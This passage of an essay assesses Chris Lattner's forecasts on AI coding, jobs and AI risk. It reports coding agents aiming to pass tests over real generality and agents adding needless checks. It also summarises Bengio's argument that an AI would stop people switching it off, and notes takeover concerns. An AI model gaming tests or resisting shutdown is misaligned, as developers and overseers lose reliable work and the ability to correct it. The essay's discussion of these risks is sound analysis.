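Lattner was right that models would cope with nearly any language. In 2026 he was pleased that they could handle even MLIR's obscure syntax. His claim that languages need no redesign is less secure. In *Local Reasoning for Global Properties*, Tratt (2026) writes that he used to say much the same but has changed his mind. He finds that AI often writes good individual functions but struggles when the code depends on the whole program. For example, it adds checks for situations that can't occur, which leads later readers to think they can. Tratt suggests that language design might help if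 the weakness lasts. In *A Language For Agents*, Ronacher (2026) says that agents do much better in languages they have seen in training, but he still expects more new languages.

### English, tests and proofs

People now state what they want in ordinary language, which is the simplest answer to Lattner's question about intent. Karpathy posted in January 2023 that "the hottest new programming language is English", and Afifi-Sabet (2026) was still discussing the line in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy*. In a 2025 talk, Karpathy used the term Software 3.0 for programs written as instructions to a language model.

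The feedback loop is now in use too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model by reinforcement learning on programming problems, rewarding it when its code passed the tests. Agents repeat the loop while they work, running a program's tests and trying again when one fails.

Bun shows how far this can go. It is a program for running JavaScript, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, its creator, published *Rewriting Bun in Rust* on the blog of Bun (2026), and disclosed that a pre-release Claude model had done much of the work. The Russian news item *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026) gives the figures from his post:

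| | Rewriting Bun |
|---|---|
| Original code | 535,496 lines of the language Zig |
| Time taken | 11 days |
| AI agents | Up to 64 copies of Claude at once |
| Cost at list prices | About $165,000 |
| Sumner's estimate for doing it by hand | Three developers for about a year |

One agent wrote code, two looked for mistakes and a fourth corrected them. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms before the team adopted it, but the team later found 19 things it had broken, which the team says it has fixed.

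The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026) that Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asked why those tests had not caught the bugs in the old version if they were thorough enough to make a million lines of unreviewed code safe. Part of the answer is that many of the old bugs were memory mistakes, and Rust's compiler rejects many of these before any test runs. Lattner designed Swift to prevent the same kind of mistake. A strict language can therefore still help when nobody writes the code by hand.

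Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, was unimpressed. By July 27 the team had still not released a stable version of the rewrite, and the number of open code changes proposed by its bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. The rewrite did work in a real product, since Anthropic was already using it in Claude Code, its coding tool. Lockwood's count suggests that deciding which changes to accept had become a substantial task.

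Lattner's doubt about proofs has held up worst. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes the system. AlphaProof combines a language model with reinforcement learning, much as Lattner had imagined for code. It writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, though people first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand. Lattner described GPT-3 fairly, but later systems can do the reasoning he thought was missing.

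Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* describes how engineers have started to apply the same tools to software. Somebody still has to decide what a program should do before anyone can prove that it does so. Even for the Fibonacci function, a person must choose whether the sequence starts with 0 or, as in some textbooks, 1.

### Ten to fifteen percent

Lattner's own use of AI gave him little reason to fear for his job. In October 2025, he told Howard in *Build to Last* (2025) that it made him 10 to 20 percent more productive, mostly as "really fancy code completion". He compared talk of replacing programmers to his time at Tesla in 2017, when he was wrongly convinced that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2020.

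He was more worried that programmers would stop trying to understand their code. He had seen a senior engineer use an agent to fix a bug. The agent removed the symptom, but its change was wrong and would have made the product much worse, so the engineer rejected it. Lattner was wary even of letting AI write tests, because a test may check an incidental detail of the code and miss its purpose. The three checks on `fib` have a similar weakness.

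Four months later he took AI coding more seriously. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had used a team of Claude agents to write a C compiler, and Lattner read through the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called the result "a milestone for the industry" and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He noticed that the agents had aimed to pass the tests, and he thought the compiler would not do well beyond them. He also saw "nothing novel" in it, since the agents had largely rebuilt what LLVM and GCC already did.

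Lattner concluded that AI was good at carrying out known ideas when success was easy to measure, but that inventing new ideas was different. That distinction is not quite right, because AlphaProof had already solved newly set Olympiad problems with no published solutions to copy. His condition that success be easy to measure has held up better, since Lean can check a proof automatically, while there is no such check for whether a new programming language is worth having.

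Lattner told all his staff at Modular to adopt AI tools and to remain responsible for the results. By the spring of 2026 the tools had become much more reliable, but he put his own gain from them at 10 to 15 percent. He explained on the Refactoring Podcast that writing code is a small part of making software, and that most of the work is deciding what to build and dealing with other people.

The arithmetic supports him as long as AI only writes code. If coding takes a quarter of a programmer's time and AI makes it twice as fast, the whole job takes 87.5 percent as long, a productivity gain of about 14 percent. If AI made coding instantaneous, the gain would be only 33 percent. He added that less experienced programmers gain "way more" than he does, so his figure is a poor guide to the profession as a whole.

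### More software, or fewer programmers?

Lattner predicted "not fewer programmers but more software" in his compiler review. Early programmers wrote in assembly language, which is close to the machine's instructions. When compilers took over that work, people wrote far more ambitious programs, and whole industries grew up around them. But the number of programmers grows only if demand for software grows faster than each programmer's output. If one person can do the work of ten, demand must grow tenfold just to keep the same number employed.

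Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. Like Lattner, he expected people to keep choosing the goals and the design for a time, and to become more productive as a result. But he thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too. Lattner's forecast depends on that not happening, and he has given no strong reason why it couldn't. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Amodei's company sells AI and Lattner was selling tools for programmers at the time.

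Beginners appear to have fared worst in the job market so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers did much better. Higher interest rates and a hiring boom during the pandemic may explain part of the fall. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI since May 2023, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That total covers every occupation in a workforce of more than 160 million, though Goldman does think AI is hurting employment in parts of the technology industry.

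Lattner told the Refactoring Podcast that Modular was hiring new graduates, partly because they had grown up with AI tools, and that teams need people at every level. He also said that "everybody is now a manager", since even a beginner using agents has to decide what the agents should do and whether the result will be easy to maintain. He acknowledged that his view might not be "aggressive enough".

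Lattner's forecast of more programmers is hard to test against job figures because he was counting people who would not use the title. In 2023 he gave the example of Excel, arguably the most popular programming language, whose users mostly don't think of themselves as programmers. Someone who asks an agent for a small app belongs in the same group. Simon Willison, a software engineer for 27 years, doubts that such people will replace specialists. In November 2026, Willison (2026) said on *Lenny's Podcast* that typing out code was the only engineering skill that was fading. He found it hard to imagine someone without technical knowledge making software good enough for other people to use.

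## How dangerous did Lattner think AI could be?

Lattner thought people could do serious harm with AI, and in 2020 he feared what would happen to people who had nothing left to strive for. He did not spend time worrying that AI would kill everyone. He gave these opinions in a few minutes towards the end of the 2020 and 2023 conversations, partly as jokes, and gave no probabilities.

Fridman did not ask about the risks of AI in 2019. When Lattner said in that conversation that "technology is itself neither good nor bad" and that what matters is how people apply it, he was talking about Java, whose compiler produces portable code that a web browser can download and run. Fridman had asked whether that was a good idea, and Lattner said it was a great one for certain problems but would be a very bad one for the lowest levels of a computer's software.

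### Misuse and machine minds

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, but held back the full model for fear that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Lattner brought this up himself when he and Fridman discussed GPT-3 in 2020. He said the social damage OpenAI had warned of was "still a concern", because "well meaning tools can be applied in very horrible ways", but gave no examples.

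Examples have since appeared. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though only a few of the attacks succeeded.

Later in the 2020 conversation, Fridman asked whether an AGI could have a sense of meaning like people's. Lattner teased him for favoring his own species and suggested that people are also just machines with an objective to pursue. He was "not prepared to say that those newfangled AGI's have no soul" just because people didn't understand them.

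This is a weaker claim than saying they would have souls. If people are machines and have minds, being a machine can't rule out having a mind. The philosopher John Searle accepted this but denied that a computer could think just by running a program. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that thinking depends on what brains physically do, and that a simulated brain need not think, just as a simulated fire doesn't burn down the neighborhood. His objection doesn't contradict Lattner, who said only that it would be premature to decide before anyone understood such systems.

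### A life without challenges

Lattner's biggest fear about AGI in 2020 was that it might leave people with no challenge and no contribution to make, which he thought would bring out the worst in them and make the world very unpleasant. This scared him more than Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. He said that "humanity, I think, needs a challenge", and mentioned raising children, taking part in a community and doing useful work. He hoped such a future was a long way off, and thought the pandemic deserved more attention.

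Some evidence supports part of this fear. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time and did less with it. Loans from the village library fell by about half, even though it had stopped charging. But the researchers mostly found apathy, which is milder than what Lattner predicted. The villagers were also very poor, whereas an economy run by AGI might make people idle without making them poor.

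The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the problem further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world where machines do everything better than people. People would lose their jobs, but the larger difficulty is that much of what they do outside work would lose its practical point too. A pill could keep them fit, and a machine might bring up their children better than they could. Bostrom replies that people would still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they enjoy for their own sake and goals they set themselves. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she has chosen the goal of getting it there herself with a club, which no machine can do for her. Other goals, such as keeping up a family tradition, would come from ties to other people.

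Lattner's hobby of making furniture and treehouses fits Bostrom's reply, because Lattner's reasons for it would hold even if a machine could make a better table. When the host of the Refactoring Podcast joked in 2026 that woodworking was Lattner's hedge against an AI future, Lattner answered that he enjoys building and discovery and likes to be proud of what he makes.

Susan Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) gives a reason to doubt Bostrom's answer. She argues that a life is meaningful when a person loves doing something that also has value beyond their own enjoyment. Someone might happily copy out *War and Peace* by hand, but the copy would have very little value. Building a treehouse for one's children meets Wolf's standard more easily than playing a round of golf. So challenges people choose for themselves might keep them content without replacing the contribution to other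 people's lives that Lattner was afraid of losing.

### The spring of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, Lattner's former boss, signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for two decades, thought it asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He also made his case at length on Fridman's podcast.

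On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Fridman released his third conversation with Lattner three days later.

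Fridman mentioned Yudkowsky when he asked Lattner about the good and bad that AI could do. Lattner told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had thought a lot about the question and that it had many parts, "everything from job displacement to Skynet". He then gave several reasons for staying calm:

- He didn't expect anyone to solve AGI in the next year.
- GPT-5 and its successors would be huge leaps too, but models were getting much more expensive to run, and the cost might slow things down.
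- If Skynet killed everyone, he would be dead, "so I don't worry about that".
- AI moves quickly, but people adapt slowly, so its uses would take time to spread. He wasn't even very worried about taxi drivers, because self-driving cars were supposed to have been ready by 2020.

Fridman objected that software can spread much faster than cars. Lattner said the answer depended on whether someone was an optimist. Other people asked whether AI would destroy everyone, while he asked "is it gonna unlock us all", for example by taking over repetitive work. He wanted that kind of progress to happen faster.

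Lattner did not say that extinction was impossible or even unlikely. He also did not mention misuse, which he had raised in 2020, or say whether he supported a pause or any other restriction.

### Next year, and the cost of GPT-5

Lattner was right that AGI would not arrive within a year. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the extinction statement, had already explained in *Human Compatible* (2019) why a longer wait is little comfort. He imagined an advanced alien civilization emailing humanity that it would arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity replying that it was out of the office. If making AI safe takes decades, people have to start long before the danger is close.

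The argument from cost has held up poorly. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it charged software developers $30 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) they sent to the model and $60 per million it wrote. GPT-5, a better model, cost $1.25 and $10 at its release in 2025. It often writes many extra tokens while it reasons, so a hard question costs more than these prices suggest. Training the most advanced models became more expensive, but companies paid for it.

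### "Then I'll be dead"

Lattner's remark about Skynet was half a joke, but it resembles an argument by the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who held that death is nothing to us because once it comes we no longer exist. That may comfort people who worry about death, but it is a poor reason not to prevent a disaster, since anyone who can prevent one is alive beforehand. The argument also doesn't account for other people's deaths. Lattner had spoken in 2020 of the purpose people find in watching their children grow up, and the children's deaths would matter whether or not he was there to mourn them.

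Even a small risk matters when so many lives are at stake. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, roughly as many as in the Second World War. The 1 percent is the weak part of this calculation, because nobody can reliably measure the chance of something that has never happened.

Bengio set out how it could happen in *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, which he published eight days before the extinction statement:

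1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can have human-level intelligence.
2. A computer that could learn as well as a person would soon overtake people, because it would also have a computer's advantages, such as copying what it knows directly to other machines.
3. Such a system could pursue goals of its own. If those goals did not include human well-being, it might do enormous harm in reaching them.
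4. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, so it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Lattner had accepted the first step in 2020, when he asked what people are if not machines. He didn't tell Fridman which of the other steps he would reject. The third step is among the most disputed because it depends on what goals training produces.

The signatories did not agree on how likely the disaster was, and their sentence gave no figure. David Krueger, a computer scientist who signed it, is among the more pessimistic. Mattila writes in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger believes human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

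### How fast does AI spread?

Lattner's strongest claim is that people adapt slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that inventions change the economy only as fast as people and organizations can rearrange their work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Lattner has seen a small version of this at his own company, Modular. He told the Refactoring Podcast that people there were adapting to AI tools at different speeds and that some were struggling.

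The history of self-driving cars only partly supports Lattner's view. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, ten days before Fridman published his second conversation with Lattner. By the spring of 2025, the company was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, but still in only a few cities.

Chatbots have spread much faster, as Fridman expected. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, and OpenAI announced more than 800 million in October 2025. These numbers don't show that work has changed as quickly, because opening a chatbot once a week is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory.

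Slow adoption gives workers time to adjust, but it does little to prevent a catastrophe. A criminal with a capable model doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy, and a laboratory can lose control of a system it has never released.

### What he has said since

Lattner's fullest later comments on AGI come from his October 2025 conversation with Howard. "I am a maximalist", he said, meaning that he wants AI in everyone's life. He objected to people who make decisions as though AGI were arriving tomorrow, and he called it "very silly" to be too paranoid and anxious to live and build a better world. He is more cautious in the transcript of the full recording than in the written summary. He told Howard that AGI might be 20 or 30 years away, that "it's not my place to speculate", and then, "Maybe it is tomorrow."

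Lattner was skeptical because he thought progress follows S-curves, which start slowly, climb steeply and then flatten. He thought pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had already flattened. He attributed AI's progress to several such curves stacked on one another, but he had "not seen that spark" of AGI. Still, we can't tell from these curves when progress will stop. Computer chips, for example, improved for decades because engineers kept finding new manufacturing methods as the old ones reached their limits.

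By April 2026 he had a more immediate worry. He said on the Refactoring Podcast that poor AI-written code was overwhelming the volunteers and engineers who maintain open-source projects. Contributors can now produce changes with little effort, but someone still has to review each one. He feared that beginners would no longer get the attention that turns them into long-term members of a project. Somebody in the LLVM community had used agents to reverse-engineer a company's proprietary tools and copy their behavior, which violated the license. Lattner said copyright "needs to evolve", because it protects the form of a program and AI can easily produce the same program in another form.

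In 2023 he also worried that very few people would be able to take part in AI if training a model cost $100 million or $100 billion. He wanted tools so simple that a radiologist could use AI without becoming an expert in it. His company, Modular, was selling such tools, but people with no commercial interest commonly fear this concentration of power too. In a September 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, Luisa Rodriguez summarized his case that a handful of superintelligent systems could effectively control everything and that nobody yet knows how to specify their values. On that view, giving more people access to AI would not be enough.

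Wider access can also make misuse easier. The conflict is sharpest over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An industry letter that Microsoft published in July 2026 argues that they strengthen competition and help "mitigate risk". Critics answer that nobody can recall a model after its release and that users can train away its safeguards. Lattner's online résumé lists more than two dozen talks and interviews since the 2023 conversation, largely about Mojo, chips and programming. It is hard to find a clear position from him on open-weight models or safety regulation. His support for open-source compilers doesn't reveal one, because a compiler can't break into a company's network by itself.
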